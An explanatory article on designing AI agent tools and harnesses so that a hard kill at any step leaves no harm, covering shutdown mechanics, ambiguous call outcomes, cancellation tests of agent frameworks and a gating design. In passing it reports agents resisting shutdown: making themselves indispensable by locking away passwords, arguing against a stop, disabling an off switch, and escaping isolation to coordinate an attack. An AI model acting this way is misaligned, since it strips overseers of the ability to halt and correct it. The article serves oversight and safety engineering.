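# Designing AI agent tools so that killing the agent at any step does no harm

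## What a hard kill interrupts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and other software does it. Agents edit files, update databases, book travel, pay invoices and write to people. The work usually takes many steps, and an operator's stop command, a power failure or a crash can end the agent between steps or in the middle of one. Any changes it has already made remain. An agent is kill-safe if it leaves nothing unacceptable behind when it stops at any moment, even if nobody ever restarts it.

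Most of the ideas come from databases, payment systems and operating systems, whose programmers have dealt for decades with programs stopping partway through their work. Agents take a wider range of actions, many of them in systems that the agent's operator does not control.

### The parts of an agent

The model only produces text. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model outputs a request, and the email is sent only if the program that holds the mail account acts on that request.

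That program is the harness. It gives the model a list of available actions, carries out the one the model picks, returns the result to the model and repeats. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) finds variants of this loop in many agent systems. Each action the model requests is a tool call, and the software that receives the call (a mail server, a payment company's system, a database) is the service. The harness and the service often have different owners. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, assigns the routing of tool calls to the "system deployer", the party that builds and operates a product on top of a model. A bank or airline at the other end is a third party with its own rules. The tool contract is what the service's provider promises about a call, such as whether the caller can repeat it, check it or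 undo it.

A side effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent. Sending a calendar invitation has a side effect, while reading the calendar normally has none that matters. Each side effect has a commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer withhold the effect on its own. For example, a mail program can drop a message that is still in its outbox, but once the recipient's server has the message, the sender can only send another one to apologize.

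Stopping an agent usually means stopping the harness, which is conventional software. As Perez points out, conventional measures halt it whatever text the model produces. The model may keep running on another company's computers, but its output no longer triggers any actions.

### Hard kill and graceful shutdown

A graceful shutdown gives a program time to reach a tidy state before it stops, while a hard kill ends it at once, with no chance to finish, save or clean up.

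On Linux, the difference is which signal the operating system delivers. A program can catch SIGTERM and run clean-up code before it exits, but according to the Linux manual's *signal(7)* page, no program can catch, block or ignore SIGKILL. Perez finds the same distinction in the standards for industrial machinery, where one category of stop cuts the power immediately and another brings the machine to a controlled halt first. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can kill people because it may release heat and pressure that the running process controls.

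A graceful shutdown is better for an agent than a hard kill, and Shavit and colleagues suggest that deployers could have to guarantee that users can gracefully shut an agent down at any time. But nobody can rely on a graceful shutdown, for several reasons.

A power cut or a crash can stop an agent before its clean-up code runs. Even when an agent gets notice, it may not have enough time to shut down. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, first signals a program to stop and then waits. Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices* gives the default wait as 30 seconds, after which Kubernetes sends SIGKILL to whatever is still running. An agent waiting for a slow software deployment could easily exceed that limit, so its graceful shutdown would end in a hard kill.

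Urgency is another reason. If an agent is deleting the wrong files, every second of orderly wind-down may cost more files.

The reason most particular to agents is that graceful shutdown depends on the program that has gone wrong. The clean-up code runs inside that program, and if the model has to decide how to clean up, a confused model makes the decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop. It also holds whoever controls the execution environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. Reversing the effects is much harder than sending a SIGKILL, because somebody has to know what they were.

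### One card charge, four places for a kill

Suppose an agent has to charge a customer's card $40. The harness records that it is about to make the charge, then sends the request over the network. The payment service charges the card, which is the commit point, and sends back a reply. The harness receives the reply and records the result.

Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, written for the payment company Stripe, lists three points where a call to make a charge can fail while the caller stays alive: while the caller is connecting, midway through the operation, and after the charge succeeds but before the caller receives the reply. A hard kill adds a fourth, because the caller can also die after receiving the reply.

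| Where the kill lands | The customer's card | The record on the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Before sending | Not charged | Intention to charge, no result |
| In flight | Not charged yet, but the charge may still go through | Intention to charge, no result |
| After the effect, before the reply | Charged | Intention to charge, no result |
| After the reply, before the harness records it | Charged | Intention to charge, no result |

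Killing the agent before it sends the payment request does not affect the card. But earlier steps may have had side effects that need to be undone, such as reserving the last item in stock.

Killing an agent while a request is in flight is riskier, because stopping the harness does not cancel the request, and the service may carry it out after the agent is gone. Dropbox's *Handling system failures during payment communication* explains that after a failure during a charge request, the money may be in the company's account or still in the customer's. Such failures are extremely rare, but Dropbox handles so many payments that several can happen in a day.

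If the kill comes after the customer is charged but before the reply arrives, the agent's side has no record of the payment. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses the term "timeout-after-dispatch" for the version of this failure in which the agent survives. The server has begun or finished the action, but the network fails before the response arrives.

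A kill between receiving the reply and writing it down is hard to prevent, even though the gap lasts only a moment, because the charge and the record are on different machines. When a program dies, its database can cancel the half-finished transaction but not the charge. In *Refactoring Towards Resilience*, Bogard explains that Stripe takes no part in the transactions of a web shop that uses it. A badly timed failure can therefore erase the order while leaving the customer charged.

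Every row in the table's right-hand column has the same entry, the ambiguous outcome, in which nothing on the caller's side shows whether the request took effect. A harness can narrow this ambiguity by marking its record a second time, immediately before it sends the request. If that mark is missing, the request was never sent, but if it is present, the request may or may not have been sent, and may or may not have taken effect. Zhang's system treats such a call as unknown. When the system restarts, it must not assume from the missing reply that nothing happened, and it must not blindly send the call again.

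A restarted agent can tell from its own notes which operations it attempted, but not whether the provider completed them. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) reports tests of a similar scheme, in which the software records each attempt before making it. In all five crash cases, the restarted software found every unresolved attempt before it ran anything further. Someone still had to determine whether the provider had completed the operation, and the paper describes the crash window as "bounded rather than closed".

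Even a capable model may be unable to tell from an error whether its action went through. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services that returned an identical timeout in either case. Li then compared pairs of cases that differed only in whether the action had gone through. The agent's first move after the timeout was the same in 87% of pairs, compared with 82% when Li ran the same case twice. Whether the action had gone through therefore made no visible difference to the agents' first moves, as one would expect if the timeout carries no information about it.

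Li's agents were still running, so they could look up the charge, if the service allowed it, or resend the request under a contract that makes repeats safe. A killed agent can do neither, which leaves the uncertainty about the charge to whoever comes next, perhaps a restarted agent, an operator reading logs, or the customer reading a card statement.

### Two invitations out of five

A kill can also do harm when every call has a clear outcome, because completing only some of the calls can itself cause a problem. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is stopped while scheduling a business meeting for five people, after it has sent two of the invitations. Both arrived, but two people are now holding time for a meeting that the other three have never heard of.

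The number of states a kill can leave behind grows much faster when an agent makes calls in parallel than when it makes them one at a time. If the agent sends five invitations one after another, a kill between calls leaves between zero and five delivered. That is six possible states, four of them partly done. If it sends all five at once, any subset may have gone out, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible states, 30 of them partly done.

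The white paper proposes that the agent prepare a fallback. In the meeting example, the agent would launch a script in advance, and if the agent terminated, the script would tell the two invitees that the meeting might not happen. This is a good way to move the clean-up out of the program being killed, provided the script runs outside the harness, since a script inside it would stop when the harness did.

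Even this is tricky, because the script has to detect that the agent has gone and needs an up-to-date list of invitees. If the agent sends an invitation before adding the person's name to the list, a kill between the two steps means that person is invited but never warned. If it adds the name first, the same kill means the person gets a warning about a meeting they never knew about. The stray warning does less harm, so the agent should add the name first. But someone has to work out the right order for each kind of action, and it won't always be so obvious.

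Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that maintaining such fallbacks becomes a significant challenge as the agent's sequences of actions grow more complex, and that a graceful fallback might in some circumstances itself require "significant agentic behavior", perhaps from a separate AI agent. If an agent is killed while rebooking a trip, with one flight cancelled, another on hold and the hotel booking partly changed, a script can't put things right by sending a single prewritten message. A second agent kept ready to fix this could also be killed partway through.

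Some evidence shows how badly agents resume half-done work, although it comes from ordinary errors and not from kills. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs of agents that write blocks of code to operate simulated apps. A block might add an item to a cart, create an address and then fail while placing the order, which leaves the first two changes in place. The agent sees the error, rewrites the block and carries on. Among cases where the database confirmed that part of the block had taken effect, Trofimov and Novikov estimate that 24.6% of recoveries did harm that remained at the end of the run (95% interval 15.6 to 34.4%). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something already done. The rest deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

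Nearly all the confirmed cases involved a shopping app, and many came from older models, so the exact figure may not apply to current agents. The harm also came from what the agent did next, so the study does not measure the damage a kill leaves behind. It is still evidence against letting an agent die at any point and relying on it to recover on restart, because the agents in the study had never stopped and could see an error message, yet they got it wrong about a quarter of the time.

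### Software that can only crash

*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) proposed abolishing graceful shutdown. A crash-only program stops only by crashing and starts only by recovering from a crash. Its off switch is entirely outside the program and uses none of its code, as when an operator sends SIGKILL or turns off the machine.

Candea and Fox argue that crashes will happen anyway, so software must be at least as ready for a crash as for a clean shutdown. Once it is, the clean shutdown is a second mechanism that adds code and bugs. Recovery code also tends to be unreliable because it seldom runs, whereas a crash-only system runs it at every start. In their casual comparison of reboot times, Windows XP took 61 seconds to reboot cleanly and 48 seconds after a crash, with no important data lost.

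An agent's tools can follow the same principle, but Candea and Fox had an easier setting, because they considered only systems inside a single data center under one administration, where the same designers could prepare every component for sudden termination. An agent's calls reach other companies' systems and other people's inboxes. Crash-only software also relies on a restart to recover, but an agent may never be restarted after a hard kill, particularly if someone killed it because it was misbehaving. Whatever makes the kill harmless must therefore already be in place, in the services and in the way the calls work. Tool builders have five main designs for this: idempotent calls, which a caller can repeat without repeating the effect; staged changes, which affect nobody else until a separate commit; dry runs, which preview a call without carrying it out; reversible calls; and leases, which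 are claims or permissions that expire at a set time unless the agent renews them.

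## What "harmless at every step" requires

A test for kill-safety has to cover every moment when the agent could be killed, and it has to check for harm that happens later. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) gives the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it stays intact until it reaches the end and breaks. If the agent were killed while the vase was still moving, a check at that moment alone would find nothing wrong.

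### The definition

Treat a task as a sequence of side effects e₁, e₂, …, eₙ. The definition needs three more pieces.

- Sₖ is the set of states that a kill can leave when the harness has recorded k effects as complete. It usually has several members, because the kill may land before the next call or anywhere inside it. For the $40 card charge, the card may be uncharged, uncharged with a request on its way, or charged without the agent's side knowing.
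- Run(s) is every state the world may pass through, starting from s, if the agent never acts again.
- A is the set of acceptable states.

The task is kill-safe if, for every k from 0 to n and every s in Sₖ, all of Run(s) lies inside A.

Requests in transit are part of s. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a planner for agents whose calls have timed out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*. They point out that a sequence with no violation so far is still not safe if a service has already accepted a request that will cause one later. Their planner therefore certifies a task as safely complete only if the goal continues to hold as each accepted request takes effect. Checking only the final state would miss some violations. For example, a delayed undo may remove a record and a later write may restore it, so the final state is correct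 but the record was missing in between.

If the agent makes calls in parallel, the test has to cover every subset of effects, not just every prefix. It also has to exclude extremely improbable futures, or no task would pass.

Programmers already prove conditions of this kind for narrower systems. *Grove*, a library for verifying distributed systems, gives each machine a "crash obligation", a statement about its stored files that must hold at all times. For the example server in *Grove* (2023), the statement is that the log file matches the list of operations the server has accepted. That condition is complete and checkable. An agent's condition is much harder to write down because it has to cover customers and inboxes as well as files.

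### What kill-safety is not

An atomic call takes effect completely or not at all, so a kill inside it can leave only two states. Atomicity doesn't make either state acceptable. A call that deletes a company's database can be atomic and still disastrous, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) records a similar case in which a single command, run to clear one project's cache, wiped a user's whole drive partition. The definition includes k = n, so a task like this fails it even though the kill doesn't cause the damage. Checking only k = n isn't enough either, because a task can end well and still pass through states where stopping would do harm.

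Crash recovery guarantees a consistent state after a restart. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) proves such a property: if a stop interrupts a series of transactions, the restarted system is in the state that follows the first k of them, where k is the number that had committed. This is useful, but it allows a state in which exactly two of five invitations have been sent. A kill-safe tool also can't rely on a restart or on the clean-up time that a graceful shutdown allows.

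Being able to interrupt an agent at any step is a separate property from kill-safety. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies seven points in an agent's loop at which a control engine must be able to intervene, and treats clean rollback after side effects as the hardest part to implement. The test procedure in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) stops a harness before it sends a request, midway through a tool call, during a retry wait and in several other phases, then checks that no new call starts and no child process survives. Testers could reuse this procedure for kill-safety if they also inspected the services right after the stop and again some time later.

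Willingness to stop concerns the agent's behavior. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generates tests in which someone clearly interrupts the agent just before a queued operation, while a deadline gives it a reason to finish. The agent passes if it does nothing except observe, pause, cancel pending work, save a checkpoint, report and ask before resuming. An agent could pass all of these tests and still do harm by stopping, for example by leaving two people expecting a meeting.

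### Rotating a key

An access key is a credential that a program uses to log in to a service. Companies replace their keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. An agent could replace a key with three calls: revoke the old key, create a new one, and install it in the program that needs it. If the agent is killed partway through, the state it leaves behind depends on the order of the calls.

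| Calls finished before the kill | Revoke, create, install | Create, install, revoke |
|---|---|---|
| None | Old key works | Old key works |
| One | No working key | Old key works, new key lies unused |
| Two | New key exists, but the program doesn't have it | New key works, old key is still valid |
| Three | New key works | New key works |

The first order leaves the program locked out after two of its four prefixes. The second never locks it out, but it can leave a stray key that a thief could use, unless the key has an expiry date.

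The second order is slightly worse than it looks, because a kill can happen during a call. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, reveals the secret half of a new key only when it creates the key. If the kill happens after that but before the harness has saved the secret, nobody can use the new key. AWS also allows only two keys per user, so the useless key fills the spare slot and the next rotation fails at its first step. The program keeps running on its aging old key until somebody notices. Installing the new key needs care too, since a half-written settings file could lock the program out even though both keys are valid.

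The official instructions add a deactivation step before deletion. Ilac's *How to Rotate Access Keys for IAM Users* tells AWS customers to create the second key, move every application to it, deactivate the old key, check that everything still works, and only then delete the old key. Google Cloud recommends the same order. Unlike deletion, deactivation is reversible, so an operator can switch the old key back on if someone forgot an application. But if a hard kill stops the agent after it deactivates the old key, it can no longer watch for failures, and the forgotten application stays down until a person connects the outage with the key.

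The second order works because the replacement is in place before the original is removed, so the two must be able to exist side by side. If a system has room for only one, the agent needs a single call that swaps them. Zhu and colleagues include a workflow that must remove an old configuration before activating the new one, and a kill between those steps leaves neither configuration active.

If the agent is rotating the key because someone has stolen it, the state before the first call is already unacceptable, so no order of calls is kill-safe. Revoking first may even be better, because a locked-out program can do less harm than a thief with access.

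### Acceptable compared with what?

A designer could compare the state a kill leaves behind with any of three baselines: the state before the task, the state that would exist if the agent had never started, or the state after the task is finished. Researchers who study side effects have examined the first two closely, but they did so to design training penalties rather than to judge kills.

The state before the task is the easiest to record, but using it as the baseline attributes every later change to the agent. In Krakovna and colleagues' simulated sushi restaurant, a customer is about to eat a dish from a conveyor belt, and a penalty for departing from the starting state gives the agent a reason to take the dish away. If an agent were killed partway through a task, the same comparison would count every order that customers had placed during the task as damage.

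Comparing with a world in which the agent never started solves this, since the customer eats the sushi there too. But nobody can observe that world. The test environment in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) estimates it by running copies of the simulation without the agent, which a real company can't do. *Low impact agency* (2023) raises another problem, which is that an agent aiming for this baseline should reverse its actions as far as possible, even if the reversal does harm. Cleaning up after a kill carries the same risk. For example, cancelling a hotel booking restores the earlier state, but it can harm a traveler who is already on the plane.

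The baselines differ most clearly when the task needs constant attention. Suppose an agent takes over the cooling valve of a chemical reactor from a human operator at noon and is killed at 2:00. With nobody adjusting the valve, the reactor overheats at 2:20.

The overheated reactor is obviously worse than the reactor at noon. But its temperature is still normal at 2:00, so the evaluator has to let events continue past then to see the overheating.

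Whether the kill did harm compared with never starting the agent depends on what "never started" means. If the operator would have stayed at the valve, the kill did harm. If nobody would have touched the valve from noon, the reactor would have overheated at 12:20, and the killed agent seems to have added two hours of safety. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the same problem with an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. Doing nothing from the start means a crash, so it can't serve as a standard of safety. A variant that compares each action with doing nothing at that moment misses the harm from the kill, because nobody is at the valve in either case.

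Comparing the result of a kill with the result of finishing the task also catches the overheated reactor, provided the batch would have finished safely. However, this test counts every unfinished task as a harm, even when the kill stops a meeting agent before it has invited anyone. It is also far too lenient when finishing the task would have been a disaster. If the agent would have wiped a drive, almost any result of killing it counts as harmless.

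The most workable baseline is probably the world in which nobody gave the agent the task and whoever did the job before is still doing it. By this standard, a kill is harmless if people lose only the benefits they hoped to gain from the agent, but not if it leaves undone a duty that somebody else would have performed. The reactor task rightly fails this test, and so does the stolen-key task if an employee would otherwise have replaced the key within the hour.

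No ordering of tool calls can make the reactor task kill-safe, because the harm comes from the calls stopping. Something outside the agent has to take over. In process plants, Perez writes, an automatic system brings the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold, and in a common design a loss of power or signal does the same. An agent running a plant with that protection could be kill-safe. But a car in the fast lane has no state in which it is safe to stop controlling it, and Lindner and colleagues call the design of safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. Experts can sometimes write a safe fallback by hand, although this takes time and isn't always feasible. The EU's AI Act requires that a high-risk system's stop procedure bring it to a halt in a "safe state", but Perez complains that such rules rarely specify what counts as one.

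### Caution as a formula

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a closely related condition. They call an agent cautious if

E[U | do(S = 0)] ≥ 0.

Here U measures how good the outcome is by the human's values, and S = 0 means the agent and any other agents it created have shut down. The "do" means the shutdown happens whatever the agent would have chosen, and E is the average over everything that might follow. Zero is the level the analyst regards as neutral, so the formula depends on a choice of baseline that it doesn't show.

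Carey and Everitt require caution to close a loophole. Even if an agent always obeys a request to shut down, and the human always makes one when shutting down would be better than going on, the agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For instance, it could move a company's passwords into a store that only it can open, so that the human could still shut it down but would never want to.

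Adding caution guarantees that expected utility is at least zero. When the human asks for a shutdown, the outcome is that of shutting down. When the human doesn't ask, continuing is expected to be at least as good as shutting down. Overall expected utility is therefore at least E[U | do(S = 0)], which caution keeps at zero or above.

Kill-safety is stricter than caution. Carey and Everitt mainly analyze one opportunity to shut down, although they note that an analyst can set up a separate problem at each time step. Kill-safety requires an acceptable result at every time step and also during calls. Caution also depends on the average outcome. Suppose a kill has a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss and a 99% chance of leaving a $2,000 benefit. The average is a gain of $980, so the agent counts as cautious if its human cares only about dollars. A designer who puts the $100,000 loss outside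 A would reject it. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because Carey and Everitt assume that U already includes any aversion to risk. The planner that Zhu and colleagues built does not allow a prohibited outcome just because it is unlikely.

Both conditions depend on what people value. A stray key to a payroll system might matter a great deal, but one to a test server hardly matters. Carey and Everitt consider this a serious problem for their own proposal, because a designer who could write down U in full could build an agent that simply maximizes it, and would have much less need for a stop button. They instead suggest methods that favor small or reversible effects and don't require a precise account of anyone's values.

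Tool builders have an easier job because they only need to list the part of U that applies to one kind of task, such as states where a program has no working key. Any such list will be incomplete, but a tester can check a tool against it.

### Would people press stop sooner?

One argument for kill-safe tools is that they change the behavior of the people in charge. It goes like this:

1. Someone supervising an agent will often be unsure whether it is misbehaving.
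2. The supervisor weighs the harm of letting it run against the cost of stopping it.
3. Part of that cost is the half-finished work that a stop leaves behind.
4. Kill-safe tools reduce that part.
5. The supervisor knows this and believes it.

The supervisor will stop the agent on weaker suspicion when stopping costs less. If p is the probability that the agent is doing harm, H is the harm a stop would prevent and C is the cost of stopping, then stopping is worthwhile when p is greater than C/H. If H is $100,000 and C is $10,000, the supervisor should stop the agent only when p is above 10%. If kill-safe tools cut C to $1,000, the threshold falls to 1%.

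Evidence from heavy industry gives some support to the second and third premises. The Energy Institute's *Willingness to act* (2016), a briefing on why plant operators hesitate to press the emergency shutdown button, lists lost production, clean-up and possible regulatory action among the consequences they face. At Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, an operator suggested shutting down a leaking unit, but staff discussed it and decided not to. The leak caught fire, and smoke inhalation affected 15,000 people.

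But the same briefing lists many deterrents that better tools wouldn't remove, including reprimands, ridicule from colleagues, deference to senior staff and doubt about whether anything is wrong. Offshore workers nicknamed the button the "P45", after the form British employees receive when they leave a job. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS, 2018) describes an explosion at a plant where an operator didn't shut down, despite clear written authority to do so without asking anyone. CCPS lists past investigations among the things that had undermined the practice of using that authority.

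The biggest problem for the second premise is that people may not weigh the consequences at all. Perez describes how a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped someone else that July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Stopping the escalator was no safer in July than in February, so the reminder and the publicity more likely explain the difference.

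Kill-safe tools don't help a supervisor who is willing to stop an agent but has no working off switch. Perez had language models code 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible in principle but never happened, what was missing was legal authority or technical capacity rather than readiness, and for agentic systems it was mostly technical capacity.

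The fourth premise is also only partly true, because a needless stop still wastes time and unfinished work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends pairing stop mechanisms with procedures for safely resuming the activity if the stop was unwarranted, but kill-safety doesn't provide those procedures.

The argument seems right for people who are already considering a stop, but weak for everyone else. It applies most directly to automated monitors, which *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests may need permission to stop agents faster than humans can react. Their designers choose a threshold for stopping, and a smaller C justifies a lower one. Kill-safe tools also make it practical to rehearse stops. An operator who has killed the agent several times during routine work and found nothing broken has good reason to accept the fifth premise.

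### Agents that resist

Making an agent's tools safe to interrupt doesn't affect whether the agent accepts being stopped. In the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can disable its off switch. Its incentive to leave the switch alone depends on two assumptions, that the robot is uncertain about what the human wants and that the human is somewhat rational, and better tools change neither. Carey and Everitt likewise distinguish caution from obedience, and an agent can have either without the other.

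A hard kill doesn't need the agent's consent. If the agent stays inside its harness, the operator can therefore treat the question of whether it accepts being killed separately from the question of what state the kill leaves behind. Kill-safe tools do not address the threat from an agent that can get around its harness.

Kill-safe tools make it harder for an agent to resist shutdown by persuasion. An agent halfway through a migration can tell its supervisor that stopping now would corrupt the customer database. With ordinary tools this may well be true, and a careful supervisor would hesitate. If the tools are kill-safe, the claim is false, and the supervisor can check the tool contract instead of relying on the agent's word.

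## Why killing the agent does not stop its calls

A hard kill ends the process that runs the harness, but by then the agent may have handed work to other programs. Suppose an agent at an online shop has to refund 200 customers for a faulty kettle. It puts 200 refund jobs in a queue, and a separate worker program sends them one at a time to the payment service. After 80 refunds, an operator notices that the agent picked the wrong customers and kills it. This doesn't stop the worker, which sends the other 120 refunds as well.

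### What outlives the process

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use the term "carrier" for anything that can keep, pass on or use an agent's authority. Some carriers are on the agent's own machine. A worker thread, a strand of work inside the harness's process, dies with that process, but a child process, a separate program that the agent started, usually outlives it. On Linux, a child process keeps running unless something kills it too, so an operator who kills only the harness can leave a script deleting files.

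An agent's calls can also take effect through outside services after the agent is killed. A request may be in flight, a refund may be queued, or a provider may later turn a reservation into a purchase. Scheduled triggers are easier to miss, because nothing is running when the operator looks. An agent killed in March may have set a timer that changes prices in April. It may also have set up a webhook, which makes a service send a message to a chosen address whenever a given event occurs.

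Agents also pass tasks to subagents, sometimes on other companies' machines, and give them credentials. A credential works until it expires or someone revokes it. Revoking the agent's own credential may not be enough, because the agent may have used it to create others.

A killed agent's mistakes can spread through other agents, even without its credentials. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) ran a smart-home service in which a planning agent gave an assistant a faulty schedule for controlling devices. When the alert came, 15 seconds after the assistant started work, about 13 wrong lamp commands were still to come, the first in 7.6 seconds. Blocking the planner's output then prevented none of them, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Cancelling queued actions would have helped little, because agents had issued only one of the 76 harmful actions that were still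 preventable at the alert.

Zhan and colleagues also recount an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, agents that were meant to be isolated from one another used shared credentials for a software repository to exchange messages. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another message board, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Stopping the old agents had evidently left a way for new ones to do the same thing.

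### Cancelling a run

Operators often don't kill the process at all. They use the cancel function of an agent framework, a library of ready-made parts for building a harness. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether such functions really stop an agent, using four conditions:

- While the agent waits for a person's approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
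- When a paused run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- Once the caller learns that a run is cancelled or has timed out, nothing further from that run takes effect.

Khan judges all four conditions at the commit point, so a tool may keep computing after a cancellation as long as it makes no external changes. The framework makers never formally promised these conditions, but Khan argues that the function names and documentation lead operators to expect them.

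The tests cover six open-source frameworks and use no language model. Each test is a small program with one control and one tool, which writes a line to a log at its commit point. In the cancellation test, the program starts a slow tool on a worker thread, cancels the run and checks whether the line appears after the caller has seen the cancellation. Khan defined failure for each test before running it, and every result was the same in at least three separate environments.

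| Framework | Acts after a cancellation? | Acts after a timeout? | Acts twice after a resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes, on a worker thread | No | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, on a worker thread | No | No |
| CrewAI | Yes, on a worker thread | Acts past the deadline, before the caller hears of it | No result |
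| LangGraph.js | Yes, even without a worker thread | Yes | Yes |

All six frameworks failed on cancellation, though three cleanly cancelled tools that yield control while they wait. Python can interrupt those tools, but it can't interrupt a thread in the middle of a blocking call, so whether a given tool stops depends on how the programmer wrote it. LangGraph.js runs on JavaScript, which can't interrupt even tools that yield control.

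The timeout results vary more. The OpenAI framework does not allow a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt, which seems the least misleading option. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the tool had acted, and only then reported a timeout. Khan also found that in all five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action, the pause did not delay other actions in the same step.

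When either version of LangGraph resumes an interrupted step, it starts the step from the beginning and repeats whatever the step did before the pause. Khan found a related fault that a hard kill could trigger. LangGraph writes a finished step's results and the next checkpoint to disk in no fixed order. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated the completed action on restart and another did not. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate action.

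Moving to a sturdier workflow engine such as Temporal solves only part of this problem. Temporal records each step of a workflow so that the workflow can resume after a crash, and in Khan's test it did not repeat a completed action. But a tool still acted after a cancellation unless it regularly reported back to Temporal, because the cancellation reaches the tool through those reports. A tool also still acted after overrunning its deadline.

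Khan found 13 public reports of users running into these faults, two of them about runs that continued after a cancellation. These reports show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but not how common it is.

When calls run on worker threads, a hard kill is better than a cancel function because it ends every thread in the process. But it may also end other agents that share the process, and it can't recall a request that a thread has already sent.

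### A gate in front of every action

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must admit every side effect. Before a tool acts, a short piece of code around it sends the gate an identifier for the run and a key that stays the same if the agent repeats the action. The gate then goes through these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse the duplicate.
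3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

A leftover thread can therefore keep computing after a cancellation, but the gate blocks it when it tries to act. In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every failure found in the six frameworks. It also adds little delay. In 20 simulated customer-service conversations, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write, and at most 3.3, while a typical conversation lasted more than half a minute. The gate released all 20 legitimate writes, but that sample is too small to rule out occasional wrongful refusals.

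The gate has to survive being killed too. When Khan killed it partway through a session, the tools did not act because they got no response from it. After a restart, the gate read its saved records and still blocked a repeat of an action it had released before it was killed.

All this depends on every side effect passing through the gate, and a single tool that a developer forgets to connect can act unchecked. The connecting code is only 22 lines of Python, but Khan considers finding every tool that needs it in a real codebase to be most of the work. The operating system can block a tool's network access to anything except the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error on first use. The network block doesn't stop tools from changing shared files or sending messages to other local programs, so those actions need further restrictions.

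For the kettle refunds, the gate has to be between the worker and the payment service. If it only checks the agent's request to add jobs to the queue, it will have let all 200 jobs into the queue before the operator cancels anything.

Even a correctly placed gate leaves a small gap between releasing an action and performing it. If the operator cancels the run during that gap, the refund can still go out. If the worker dies during it, the refund never happens, but the gate has already recorded it as released and will reject it as a duplicate when the worker restarts. Khan acknowledges that the gate cannot recall an action it has released.

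### Asking the service to stop

An operator can also ask the service itself to cancel the work. Two widely used standards support such requests: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents give tasks to other agents. In both, the receiver might not fulfil the request.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (version dated July 28, 2026) says that a server should stop processing a cancelled request, but may ignore the cancellation if the work has already finished or cannot be cancelled. Over a web connection, the server must treat a client's disconnection as a cancellation. A hard kill closes the client's connections, so it counts as a cancellation, but after a power cut the server may take a while to detect that the client has gone. If a tool runs on the same machine and exchanges messages directly with the harness, the client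 has to send a cancellation message, which it cannot do once it has been killed.

A server that accepts a cancellation may be unable to enforce it. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* guide for Ruby programmers explains that the software does not forcibly end a tool's code. A long-running tool has to check repeatedly whether it has been cancelled, so a tool without that check keeps running.

The rules for cancelling longer jobs are weaker still. The July version moved these jobs into an optional extension, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Under the extension, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server answers a call with a task identifier and then works in the background. That answer ends the original request, so a later disconnection does not cancel the work. To cancel it, the client has to send a separate request. The server must acknowledge this request but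 is "not obligated to actually stop the work", so the task may still finish normally.

The extension allows a client to delete everything it knows about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation, which is a bad idea if anyone may later need to find out what happened. The extension also recommends saving task identifiers to disk so that a client can check on its tasks after a crash. But if the agent is killed after the server creates a task and before the harness saves its identifier, the task is left running and the agent's side has no record of the identifier.

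A2A also does not guarantee cancellation. The server will attempt to cancel a task but may not succeed, according to pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, the documentation of an A2A software library. Google Cloud's *Method* reference for A2A cancellation tells callers to expect no further updates about the task where the agent supports cancelling. The task could still be acting after updates stop, and after a hard kill there may be nobody listening for them. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, also allows the receiver not to cancel.

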